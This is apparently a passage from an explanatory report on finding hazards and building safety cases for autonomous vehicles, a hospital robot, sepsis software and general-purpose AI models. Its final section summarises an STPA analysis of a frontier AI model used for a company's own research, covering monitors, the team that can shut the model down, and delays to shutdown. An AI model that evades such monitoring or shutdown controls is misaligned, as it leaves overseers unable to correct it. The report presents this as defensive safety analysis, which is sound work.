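The hazard list can become outdated without anyone noticing, as it apparently did when Waymo's August 2025 release changed how its cars predict other road users' intentions. After a software change, the team should trace which functions use the changed output, apply the guide words and decision tables to those functions again, and then rerun its stored scenarios. All eight ANYbotics engineers said such reruns were a valuable use of the search tool.

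But the ANYmal experiment shows that rerunning old tests is not enough. Khatiri and colleagues ran the 429 tests on a newer navigation program, then repeated the search to create 422 tests aimed at that program.

| Program | Tests created for | Reached the goal | Safety stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Older program | 40.3% | 42.2% |
| Newer | Older program | 71.2% | 7.7% |
| Newer | Newer program | 68.3% | 11.1% |

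The newer program was clearly better, but it had weaknesses of its own. In the scene with two offset boxes, none of the old tests led to a safety stop, but 8.3% of the new ones did. A team that only reran the old tests would have missed this problem.

Retraining a model requires a wider check than changing one rule, because it can alter the output for any image. If the hospital team adds pictures of people on crutches to the training data, the detector may get worse at finding people in wheelchairs even as its overall recall improves. The team therefore has to measure recall again for every group.

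Moving a system to a new location can create hazards even if its software doesn't change. For example, the hospital might move the robot to the corridor beside the fracture clinic. The robot's team would then have to revisit the operating domain and survey the new corridors, because the old list of people and objects may no longer fit. The National Academies describe the same problem in medical imaging systems trained on data from a university hospital and then used in a hospital with a very different mix of patients. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy advises that teams may need to monitor throughout a system's life whether their operating scenarios and assumptions remain valid.

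Repeating the whole analysis for every release would be impractical for a company that updates its software every few weeks. Tracing which functions a change affects keeps the work manageable when the change is local, but helps much less when the changed part feeds into almost everything, as a prediction model does. The team then depends more on a fresh search and on releasing the update to a few vehicles before the rest of the fleet.

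### From a field event to the hazard log

Another Zoox recall quickly followed a single event. On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stopped, empty robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could lose track of a person lying next to the vehicle when it was stationary or moving at less than half a metre per second.

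Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles. Within a week it had confirmed the cause, written an update and tested it in simulation and with real vehicles. It then verified the update, installed it on all affected vehicles on 21 May and resumed operations. The recall covered 270 vehicles and software going back to August 2024.

The Cruise crash nineteen months earlier had given other developers a reason to test for this. Zoox may have considered the hazard, since a separate system detected impacts and alerted remote staff. But Zoox cited that system only for higher speeds, and its vehicle was stationary in May.

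The hospital team might learn of an unlisted scenario from a nurse's report. A patient was walking slowly along the corridor with a drip stand, and the robot drove between her and the stand and caught the tube. The patient was unhurt. The detector had reported her position correctly, and the software had kept the required distance from her.

The team first stops the robot from overtaking people, then reconstructs the event from the camera images and checks the hazard log. The log has entries for hitting a person and for hitting equipment, but none for passing between a person and equipment, so this is an unlisted hazard rather than a badly controlled one. The team then searches three months of recordings for moments when the robot passed close to somebody and the motor current jumped. Suppose it finds four more cases, two involving drip stands, one an oxygen cylinder on wheels, and one a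 child holding a parent's hand.

The team records the hazard as "the robot passes between a person and something or someone they are attached to", because an entry that covered only drip stands would have left out the child. The entry lists the nurse's report and the four recordings as its sources. It leads to a requirement not to enter such gaps, new training images, tests with tubes and held hands, and an indicator that counts close passes. The safety case also needs a correction, because its argument was that keeping a set distance from each person was enough. Other hospitals that use the same robot need the new entry too, because their patients also walk with drip stands.

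## How can a safety case argue that enough hazards have been found?

After its workshops, simulations and trial deliveries, the hospital team must argue in its safety case that it has found enough hazards. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy acknowledges that nobody can prove they have found every hazard, and asks teams to show that the way they searched justifies "sufficient confidence" in the list.

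The team can support its top claim by arguing that the search was good enough to find the hazards that matter, and that the robot would cope with many of those the search missed.

### Arguing from the quality of the search

In the SACE template for a whole safety case, the list of hazardous scenarios is an *assurance claim point*, a place where the team must add a separate argument for trusting an item. Burton and Herd write in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* that such a confidence argument should give grounds for believing the item, identify the remaining uncertainties, and show that they are too small to cause concern.

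Hawkins and colleagues give a pattern for this argument. Its top claim, that all hazardous scenarios are identified, rests on the three claims below, each of which could be true while the hospital robot's list is incomplete.

| Claim | Evidence | How the list could still be incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| The team correctly analysed the decisions in all operating scenarios | Decision analysis report | Nobody wrote a scenario in which a patient leans on the stationary cart |
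| The analysis adequately considered the robot's interactions with its surroundings | The same report | The description of the operating domain leaves out drip stands |
| Validation gives confidence in the list | Validation report | The reviewer checked the list against the same description of the domain |

The first two claims depend on the scenarios and operating domain that the team wrote down at the start. SACE requires a separate argument that these are good enough, but the same difficulty applies there, since nobody can prove that a description of a hospital corridor is complete either.

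Validation can add confidence if it draws on information the analysts did not use. A reviewer who spends a night in the hospital corridor may notice drip stands that the team overlooked. A reviewer who reads only the team's documents can find mistakes in the analysis, but will find few things in the domain that the team overlooked. Simulating the team's own scenarios has the same limit.

In the pattern's diagram, the top claim is that "all" hazardous scenarios are identified, but Hawkins and colleagues explain it as meaning that the team has "sufficiently" identified them. The hospital team should use the second wording, because no evidence could support the claim that all of them have been identified.

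Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote another set of templates at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, for the UK's defence research laboratory. They divide the argument for a hazard analysis into six claims. Three are that the analysis used suitable criteria for judging risk, an appropriate method, and suitably qualified and experienced people. The other three are that it identified all relevant scenarios, all credible causes and all potential controls. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that completeness is hard to demonstrate, and ask the team to show that it used all reasonable means to achieve it.

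The weak point in this argument is the inference that good people using a good method will produce a complete list of hazards. The two teams in the warfarin study produced very different lists, although either team could have supported the first three claims with good evidence. A safety case therefore also needs evidence about the list itself, such as a comparison with incident reports from similar robots.

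The word "credible" can also hide omissions. Bloomfield and colleagues allow a team to leave out very unusual causes if it justifies doing so. At Cruise, staff called a scenario unrealistic after it had already happened. A reviewer should therefore be able to read each cause that the hospital team dismissed and the team's reason for dismissing it.

### Recording doubts in the argument

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim or its support. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, while an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to distrust the support, although the claim may still be true. Bloomfield and colleagues include defeaters in the safety case so that a reader can see each doubt next to the claim it affects and check how the team dealt with it.

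Suppose the hospital team writes the claim "all hazards of the hospital robot are identified" and asks a reviewer to challenge it. The reviewer might record these doubts.

| Doubt | Kind | Response | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drove between a patient and her drip stand, and the hazard log had no entry for this | Rebutting | Add the hazard and stop claiming "all" | Other omissions of this sort |
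| Nobody who works at night attended the workshops | Undercutting | Interview night staff and walk the corridors at 3 a.m. | Other groups that the team has not asked |
| The recordings do not show which people the detector missed | Undercutting | Check random footage and jumps in motor current | Brief misses without contact |
| The validation used the team's own description of the corridors | Undercutting | Ask a porter from another hospital to list hazards before seeing the team's list | Assumptions that both hospitals share |

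The drip stand event alone makes the original claim false. The team could replace it with one it can support: "We searched for hazards in the stated operating domain with the methods and people listed here, and the remaining doubts are acceptable given the robot's low speed and safeguards." The new claim is less impressive, but an assessor can check every part of it.

Resolving a doubt does not always justify more confidence, as the doubt about night staff shows. Suppose the night staff name two hazards that nobody had listed: a confused patient who follows the robot off the ward, and the cable of a floor-polishing machine. The team adds both to the log and marks the doubt as resolved. But because one new group found two omissions, the original search was worse than the team thought, and other groups would probably find more. The team would have had better grounds for confidence if the night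 staff had found nothing new.

When a team doubts that it has found enough hazards, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest consulting a broader range of experts and running more simulations. They acknowledge that these measures may only reduce the doubt, and that the team may have to change its claim. They add that a team that doubts its reviewers also has reason to doubt the reviewers' list of defeaters. Another layer of review could address this, but they warn against making the case disproportionately complex.

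There is no accepted way to turn the remaining doubts into a single number. Burton and Herd mention several mathematical methods, but each depends on confidence values that somebody has to assign. Most teams conclude by judging that the doubts no longer matter much, and a reader can disagree with that judgement.

### Three estimates of what is missing

A team can also use its own data to estimate how much it has not yet seen.

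The *Good–Turing estimate* goes back to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Suppose the hospital team sorts 10,000 recorded encounters into types, such as "porter pushing a bed towards the robot", and finds that 120 types occur exactly once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is then roughly

120 / 10,000 = 1.2%

Of the 10,000 recorded encounters, 120 are of a type that appears only once in the records. Each of those would have been a new type if it had come last. At that rate, a robot with 200 encounters a day would meet two or three new types daily, most of them harmless.

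The estimate assumes that the encounters are independent and come from an unchanging mix. If a visitor with a cello passes the robot five times in one afternoon, that type counts as seen five times, which makes the estimate too low. If the hospital opens a fracture clinic, the old records no longer represent the corridor. The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts encounters into types. If the team merges similar types until only 12 types occur once, the estimate falls to 0.12%, although the robot and the corridor have not changed.

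Applying the estimate to near misses makes it more relevant to safety. If 60 near misses in a year include nine types that each occurred only once, the chance that the next near miss will be of a new type is about 15%. This figure doesn't measure how many hazards remain unseen, and with only 60 events it is very uncertain.

For a count, the team can *compare two independent lists*. Suppose one group lists 40 hazards, another lists 30, and 20 appear on both. The second group found half of the first group's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, its 30 entries imply a total of 60:

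40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 50 different hazards, so the groups missed about 10. Biologists use the same formula to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many animals in a second catch carry marks.

The calculation assumes that the groups work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. But both groups will notice the obvious ones. Suppose 16 of the 20 shared hazards are so obvious that any group would list them. Among the harder ones, the first group found 24, the second found 14, and only four appear on both lists. The estimate for the harder hazards is then 24 × 14 / 4 = 84. Adding the 16 obvious ones gives a total of 100, which raises the estimate of missed hazards from 10 to 50 for the same two lists. Conversely, if engineers consider only the software and porters only the corridor,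 their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high.

In practice, analysts must also decide what counts as a match. In the comparison by Sulaman and colleagues, 11 of the 22 hazards from STPA matched 13 of the 21 from FMEA. With 11 matches, the formula gives 42 hazards, of which the two analyses missed 10. With 13, it gives about 36, of which they missed five or six. Neither list included a human error, and the formula cannot show that both analysts overlooked the same kind of hazard. In the warfarin study, fewer than half of the entries on each list matched, so there were at most 30 matches between lists of 61 and 72. The formula then gives at least 146 risks, compared with about 103 that the teams had listed. This gap is a good reason to keep looking, although the estimate is not a reliable count of the risks.

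The *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the rate of a harmful event that has not yet occurred. If the event has a chance *p* in each delivery, the chance of *n* deliveries without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* harmless deliveries, the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

For 10,000 harmless deliveries, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or one harmful event in about 3,300 deliveries. At 50 deliveries a day, the robot could still cause a harmful event as often as every 67 days. If the acceptable risk is one broken hip in twenty years of service, the robot would need to run for 60 years without one to show that it meets the target. Ten robots could collect the same evidence in six years if they ran the same software in similar corridors. One broken hip during that time would raise the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

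The rule also assumes that somebody notices every harmful event and that the deliveries are independent and equally risky. A substantial software update means that deliveries before and after it are no longer equally risky, so the team cannot simply carry its old count forward. However, the rule covers both listed and unlisted hazards, because it counts harm from any cause.

### Many rare hazards

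These estimates work better when a few fairly common hazards account for most of the danger, and badly when there is a *heavy tail* of hazards that are individually rare but together make up much of the risk. Two hypothetical corridors show the difference. In each, the team has recorded 10,000 encounters and found 120 types that occurred once.

| | Corridor A | Corridor B |
|---|---|---|
| Types not yet seen | 120 | 12,000 |
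| Chance of each, per encounter | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance that the next encounter is of a new type | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| The same chance after 50,000 more encounters | 0.008% | 1.14% |

In corridor A, another 250 days of operation would reveal nearly all the missing types. In corridor B, the team would discover and deal with about 585 new types in that time, and the next encounter would still be almost as likely as before to involve a new type. The Good–Turing estimate is accurate in both corridors at the start, but the team cannot tell from the estimate which corridor they are in.

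The number of types that occurred exactly twice helps distinguish the two corridors, since it would be about 60 in corridor A and probably zero or one in corridor B. But a real corridor mixes common, rare and extremely rare types, and 10,000 encounters provide little information about a type that occurs once in ten million.

A heavy tail also undermines the comparison of lists, because hazards that hardly anyone would think of rarely appear on either list and so have almost no effect on the overlap. A heavy tail weakens the rule of three as well, because a long period without harm mostly shows that the common situations are safe.

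None of the three estimates measures severity. A visitor with a cello and a patient lying under a blanket would each count as one unseen type of encounter, regardless of the harm that could result. The team can apply the rule of three to serious injuries alone, but these are so rare that the number of deliveries required soon becomes impractical. Multiplying 1.2% by an average severity would not help, because nobody knows how severe the unseen cases are.

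Burton and Herd discuss the underlying problem using the economist Sheila Dow's hierarchy of uncertainty. People can measure probability only if they know the range of possible outcomes and the structure that produces them. Without that knowledge, they cannot produce reliable numbers and have to rely largely on qualitative judgement.

Estimates of how many hazards remain unfound are better at showing that a list is too short than that it is long enough. If 15% of near misses are of new types, or two lists hardly overlap, the team should keep searching. A low estimate is weaker evidence, because shared blind spots, coarse sorting of hazards into types, and a heavy tail of rare hazards can all produce one. A safety case that includes such an estimate should state the assumptions behind it in the same place.

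### Confirmation bias

Leveson, who developed STPA, has a more basic objection to safety cases. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend towards *confirmation bias*, looking for evidence that it is safe and interpreting doubtful evidence as support. She thinks engineers should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe.

The Nimrod review supports her concern. Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about thirty years. The safety case therefore became a paperwork exercise, which may help explain how a critical fire hazard could remain open and unclassified in the log. But Nimrod is one accident, and the team wrote the safety case decades after the aircraft entered service. It shows that a safety case can fail in this way, but not how often this happens or whether another form of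 assessment would have avoided the bias.

One remedy is *independent challenge*, but formal independence is not enough. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which, according to the review, approved BAE Systems' work without properly checking it. A reviewer also needs time, access to the evidence and a reason to find problems. The hospital could, for example, judge its reviewer partly by how many real omissions they find. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a *counter case*, an argument that the claim is false. This comes closest to what Leveson wants, because it gives someone the task of showing that the list is incomplete.

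Without outside review, a manufacturer can end up judging its own argument. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly steps in after the vehicles are on the road. In comments to NHTSA on the draft UN rules for automated driving, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) warned that a safety case under this system could become a "documentation exercise", and asked for evaluation by the agency or by independent experts.

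*Explicit doubts* in the argument also help, because they make weaknesses harder to overlook. But a team under pressure may list only doubts it can easily answer, so outsiders should write some of them.

The team can also *state the residual risk*. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to direct attention to the remaining danger. For the robot, the statement might read: "In six months of service, we found five hazards that were not in the log. None caused an injury. We expect to find more, and some may involve patients who cannot move out of the way." The hospital's managers can then decide whether to accept that risk, which they could not do if the safety case only showed that the team had followed an approved method.

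These measures answer much of Leveson's objection, but they depend on people who are willing to delay or stop the project. If the hospital has already announced the robot's first day of service, even a good counter case may have little effect.

### Coping with hazards that nobody listed

The second argument is that the robot will remain acceptably safe in many situations the team did not foresee. SACE includes a separate claim about safety outside the operating domain. To support this claim, the team assesses what could happen outside the domain, how the robot recognises the boundary, how it enters and leaves the domain, and which behaviour carries the least risk while it is outside.

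Recognising the boundary is often the hard part. A team that has thought of wet floors can fit a sensor for them, but otherwise the robot may drive from a dry floor onto a wet one without detecting the change.

A run-time monitor can give some protection without identifying the cause of a problem. It is also simpler than the system it monitors, so engineers can concentrate their checks on it. The Adelard template divides monitoring into three guards, which the hospital robot could use as follows.

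| Guard | Hospital robot | Dependence on the hazard list |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Stops if the corridor is darker than in the tests | High, because somebody had to identify darkness as a problem |
| Health | Stops if the camera picture freezes | Moderate, because the team has to know how parts fail |
| Behaviour | A laser scanner stops the robot if anything solid is within its stopping distance | Low, because the rule applies to every solid object |

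The scanner would stop the robot for a hospital bed, a suitcase or a patient on crutches, even if no one had listed them. But it might not detect the thin tube between a patient and her drip stand, and it protects only against collisions, so it would not keep the robot from blocking a corridor.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a monitor that depends much more on the hazard list. It estimates how reliable a self-parking car's learned object detector is at a given moment. The developers start from a hazard, such as a collision with a hidden pedestrian, and use a fault tree to identify conditions that contribute to it, such as rain, fog, snow, lighting, the angle of the sun and the car's speed. While the car drives, a statistical model combines measurements of these conditions with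 information about the data, the detector and its testing to estimate expected performance and the uncertainty of that estimate.

Such a monitor can respond to an untested combination of rain and low sun, but not to a condition missing from the hazard analysis, such as a reflective floor. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use simulation results to refine the limits of the operating domain automatically. Their example shows why engineers should check the refined limits. For the same light, fog and sun angle, one rule puts a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain outside the domain, while another puts it inside.

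*Limits on use* do not depend on detection. Halving the robot's speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter, no matter what it hits or why. The hospital could also start by delivering only in the daytime, when staff are nearby, and only loads that cannot scald anyone. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limited initial deployment as a way to gain experience when failure rates are hard to estimate. These limits address the weakness that all three estimates share, because they reduce the severity even of hazards that nobody has identified.

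The limits make the robot less useful, so the hospital may be tempted to relax them after a few months without incident. By the rule of three, at 50 deliveries a day, such a record is very little evidence about rare and severe harm.

### When the fallback is dangerous

A monitor needs a safe *fallback* to switch to. For a robot or a car, this usually means stopping, calling a person or pulling over. Each of these can create a new hazard, as the Cruise car's pull-over did. Bloomfield and colleagues list "controls introduce new failures" as one of their defeaters and recommend reviewing every control for such effects.

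A more cautious monitor also triggers the fallback more often. If the robot's monitor stops it needlessly in one encounter out of 500, at 200 encounters a day it will do so about every two and a half days. Each stop carries only a small risk, but staff may learn to push the robot aside. The team therefore has to compare the harm the monitor prevents with the harm its stops may cause, and it has good data only on the harm from stops.

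Analysing the fallback is a much smaller task than listing everything that could trigger it, and the team can do it without knowing why the robot stopped. If the robot has three fallback actions and the corridor has 12 distinct sections, there are 36 combinations to examine. For each one, the team asks who might be nearby, who might need to get past and what happens if the robot stays there for ten minutes.

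The safe response depends on where the robot is and what has happened. In a wide section of corridor, the robot can stop. In a fire door, it could first creep clear of the doorway. If it has just touched something, though, a person should look underneath before it moves, because a fallback designed for one emergency can be wrong for another. If the corridor is on fire and someone is under the robot, neither staying nor moving is safe, so the team should also give staff a quick way to lift the robot by hand.

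### What the UN rules require

In June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted two texts that set out UN rules for automated driving. The rules call for parts of both lines of argument, but neither text had made the requirements binding everywhere by early December 2026.

UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to an agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, according to a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It can therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027, although UN News said in June that this was "roughly one month" away.

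The other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, was made under an agreement that includes the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of such a regulation into its own law, and has to give written notice if it decides it cannot.

The rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system, according to UN News. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments are credible, monitor and report how the vehicles perform in service, and install equipment that records safety-relevant data. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs,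 a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

The passages of Regulation No. 185 on finding scenarios bear most directly on completeness. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several of them. The manufacturer must describe how it identifies and generates scenarios, using recorded data, expert knowledge and random variation. The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations, failures and cases in which the vehicle has to start a fallback. The manufacturer must also explain the methods, metrics and targets it uses to judge whether it has covered the operating domain. Assessors then consider simulation, track tests and road tests together, and look for "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", including conditions at and beyond the domain's boundaries.

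Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a strict interpretation. The quoted passages do not set a numerical target, but leave the manufacturer to propose one and the assessor to judge it. That is reasonable, since a single percentage would mean different things for a motorway shuttle and a city taxi. But a high coverage figure shows only that the tests included most of what the manufacturer described. If the description leaves out school buses, the tests can cover all of it without including one. People could also disagree about which scenarios are "foreseeable", as they did at Cruise about which scenarios are realistic.

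The monitoring requirements can correct some of these omissions after release. Consumer Reports welcomed the draft's reporting rules, but asked that American reports also include the distance driven, any use of remote assistance, and whether the vehicle was outside its operating domain. Calculating a crash rate requires the distance driven as well as the number of crashes.

In autumn 2026, regulators were still working out how to apply the rules. Working papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs show that the United Kingdom had found requirements without matching assessment provisions, and the reverse. The UK also listed open questions about the "mitigated risk condition", the UN rules' version of a safe stop, including how to assess its risk and what the vehicle has to do afterwards. Another British paper raised the possibility of new requirements for vehicles that do not receive expected remote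 support. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. It plans to accept comments until 31 July 2027.

Japan asked how the rules should treat *end-to-end* systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. It was concerned that people have limited insight into how such a model makes decisions, and may struggle to reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. In a SACE-style analysis of such a system, analysts could still define hazardous scenarios by listing what might be on the road and what the car might do. But if the car failed to stop for a pedestrian, they would find it much harder to tell whether it had not detected her or had detected her and made a bad decision. That would make it harder to choose the right remedy.

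## Which hazards need extra attention in clinical software and general-purpose AI models?

When a self-driving car hits somebody, people notice and look for the cause. Harm from clinical software is usually harder to notice, because it happens through something a doctor or nurse then does or fails to do. The patient was already ill, so people may not suspect the software. General-purpose AI models are even harder to analyse, because their developers cannot say in advance what people will use them for.

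### Hazards that accuracy figures do not show

Sepsis shows both the promise and the hazards of clinical software. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection goes wrong and causes life-threatening organ failure. More than 40% of patients with septic shock, the most severe form, die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors give intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays low, vasopressors to raise it.

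Software can do harm by omission, as when SACE's insulin pump fails to adjust its dose or a warning program fails to raise an alert. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning program, caught only 33% of sepsis cases in an independent validation, and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, for every 1,000 patients with sepsis, the program would miss 670 and raise about 2,420 false alerts alongside 330 true ones. Staff who have answered seven false alerts for each true one may well respond more slowly to the next.

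*Delay* can do harm even when an alert is correct. The same review describes a study of another program, TREWS, across more than 590,000 patient encounters. When clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they left it unaddressed. Clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so the two patient groups may have differed in other ways, and speed may explain only part of the gap. Still, a hazard log for such a program needs an entry for correct alerts that arrive when nobody is free to respond.

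*Over-reliance* is harder to measure because it depends on the doctor as much as on the software. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians considered a sepsis case. They were sceptical of AI advice on routine steps, such as the first dose of fluid, and more open to it on complex ones, such as the choice of vasopressor. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but their answers raise the worrying possibility that doctors rely on software most where they are least able to check it.

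An experiment can show whether doctors simply follow software's advice only if some of the advice is questionable. If the advice always matches normal practice, a doctor who simply follows it can't be distinguished from one who agrees with it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios. Experts picked 12 of them to vary how closely the software's doses matched what doctors had actually given.

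Software can also *change the workflow* around it. Suppose nurses used to check on every patient each hour, and the ward now sends them wherever the warning program raises an alert. A patient whom the program misses gets less attention than before, even though the program's accuracy hasn't changed since the hospital bought it. The delivery robot creates a similar hazard when it replaces porters who used to find fallen patients.

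The final hazard is *patients unlike those in the data*. The sepsis software in that prescribing experiment learned from 17,083 patients in a database of intensive care admissions to teaching hospitals in Boston between 2001 and 2012. A small hospital in another country will have different patients, and treatment has changed since then. The records can also lack information that is obvious at the bedside. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid lost through the skin and breath, which no electronic record captures. The software may therefore recommend more fluid for a patient who the doctor can see already has too much.

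### The AI Clinician and its four hazardous scenarios

The software trained on the Boston data is the AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors. It learned from recorded treatments, receiving a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if not. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to the AI Clinician and is one of the few published studies that follow a clinical AI system from a list of hazards to test results.

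Experts do not agree on how to treat sepsis, and no simulator is good enough to explore dangerous doses safely, so Festor and colleagues relied on clinical experts and the literature. For each of the two drugs, they asked when a patient might get too little or too much. This is similar to how a HAZOP team would apply "less" and "more", and it gave four hazardous scenarios. The table shows how often patients in the records were in each condition, and how often their doctors then made the hazardous decision. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in circulation.

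| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition occurred | Doctors' hazardous decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressors and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| High blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressors | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

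Festor and colleagues first compared the original AI Clinician with the doctors. They repeated the comparison at a range of blood pressure limits, because there is no agreed threshold for pressure that is too low or too high. The software made significantly fewer hazardous recommendations in three of the scenarios. The difference was not significant in the scenario with low central venous pressure, which was by far the rarest.

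They then retrained the software with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure they reached by trial and error.

| | Hazardous decisions out of 984,269 | Reduction compared with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 (2.2%) | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 (2.0%) | 6% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 (1.9%) | 12% |

(The doctors' decisions in the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the total here. Some decisions may belong to two scenarios, or one of the figures may be a misprint.)

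The overall rate of 2.2% is as misleading as the robot detector's 99% recall, because most patients were in none of the four conditions at any given moment. Among those with low blood pressure, more than half of the recorded decisions counted as hazardous.

Some of these decisions may not have been mistakes. Festor and colleagues also trained a model to predict when doctors would make a hazardous decision. Untreated low blood pressure was associated with less severe illness, so doctors may have chosen to tolerate it. Some patients were probably near the end of life, although the researchers had tried to exclude them. Doctors also sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose after a bleed around the brain. Because the same dose can be hazardous for one patient and right for another, each entry in the hazard log has to specify which patients it covers.

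The 12% reduction is also modest. The retrained software still recommended decisions that Festor and colleagues call "obviously" dangerous nearly 19,000 times, and they counted these in the training data, not in the unseen data that AMLAS requires. On their estimate of overall decision quality, the retrained software scored 90, the original 99.5 and the doctors 0. But the score depends on the reward, which the penalties had changed, and nobody measured what happened to patients who received the recommended doses. The study does show that developers can turn a listed hazard into a number and train the software to reduce it.

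Unlisted hazards get no penalty, and Festor and colleagues name several they left out, such as giving a large dose of fluid quickly to a patient with heart failure. All four of their scenarios concern the dose. None covers a late recommendation, a doctor who accepts a recommendation without thinking, or a missing entry in the patient's record, and the researchers could not have tested most of these on old records. They leave field trials and the study of how doctors use the advice to later work. Research in this area as a whole has the same gap. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, finds that most of the evidence still comes from past records and that unsupervised use would need stronger support.

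### What the NHS standards require

In England, manufacturers of health software manage such hazards under the standard DCB0129, and the hospitals and other care organisations that use the software do so under DCB0160. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that manufacturers have to manage clinical risks from design to delivery, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer, while care organisations have to assess the risks of introducing and using the software.

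The division makes sense for hazard identification because a manufacturer can find out that its program misses a type of patient, but only the hospital knows whether it has reorganised the nurses' rounds around the program's alerts.

The current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018, and NHS England acknowledges that they do not adequately address the risks of AI. In 2025 it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All identified critical gaps, including AI governance and how complex systems interact, and wanted the standards updated and kept mandatory. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. Health bodies must "have regard to" the present standards, and future versions will probably impose a stricter legal duty to comply.

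Many organisations do not follow even the existing rules. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* summarises a survey of NHS hospital trusts and regional care boards. The organisations surveyed were using nearly 15,000 digital technologies, of which 70% had no documented safety assurance and only 17% were fully assured. The 211 that responded had on average about one full-time safety officer each, for some 70 technologies, and the true capacity was probably lower because many of these officers had other duties. Without documentation, the next team has nothing to check or extend, even if someone did consider the hazards. With so little staff time, local hazards are likely to be neglected most, since no manufacturer can list them on the hospital's behalf.

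### Why the usual starting points are weak for general-purpose models

The AI Clinician recommends doses of two drugs for one kind of patient, and its developers could build a hazard list from that specific use. Developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, have no such specific use to start from.

If a hospital uses a general-purpose model to draft discharge letters, a team following SACE would begin with the system's tasks and operating domain. Drafting letters is a clear task, but a doctor can type anything into the same box, including a question about a dose or a request to translate bad news for a patient's family. The hospital can restrict what its own system accepts. The company that trained the model cannot list all its tasks, because the same model may also be screening job applicants and writing code for a bank. Each use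 can lead to different losses, and the company sees few of them.

Lee and colleagues add several reasons why methods from aviation or nuclear power do not transfer easily. Developers discover many of these models' abilities only after training, so nobody can trace those abilities back to a requirement. A model's behaviour also depends on the surrounding system, including the wording of the instructions, the documents the model can retrieve and the tools it can use. Aircraft software stays frozen after certification, but a supplier may change the model without the hospital's agreement, and the discharge letters could change overnight as a result.

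These are differences of degree. The hospital robot also encounters situations that its team never described, and Waymo's software update changed how its cars behaved around school buses. But the robot's team can walk along the corridor and record what is there, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable place to inspect and usually begins with a short list of ways the model might do great damage.

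### What STPA added to a list of threats

Such a list consists of *threat models*, which describe how a particular kind of harm could come about. AI companies mostly draw them up in workshops and discussions with experts. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, the safety researcher Simon Mylius examined what a structured method could add. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models. His example was an AI company that uses a language model for its own research without knowing how far it can trust the model. Other researchers had already outlined a safety case for this situation, in which the threat was a leak of the company's confidential code.

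Mylius drew a control diagram that included the model, the programs and people who check its work, and the team that can shut it down. Going through the commands one by one turned up causes of several kinds:

- The team might delay a shutdown because managers want the research finished and security staff lack the authority to insist.
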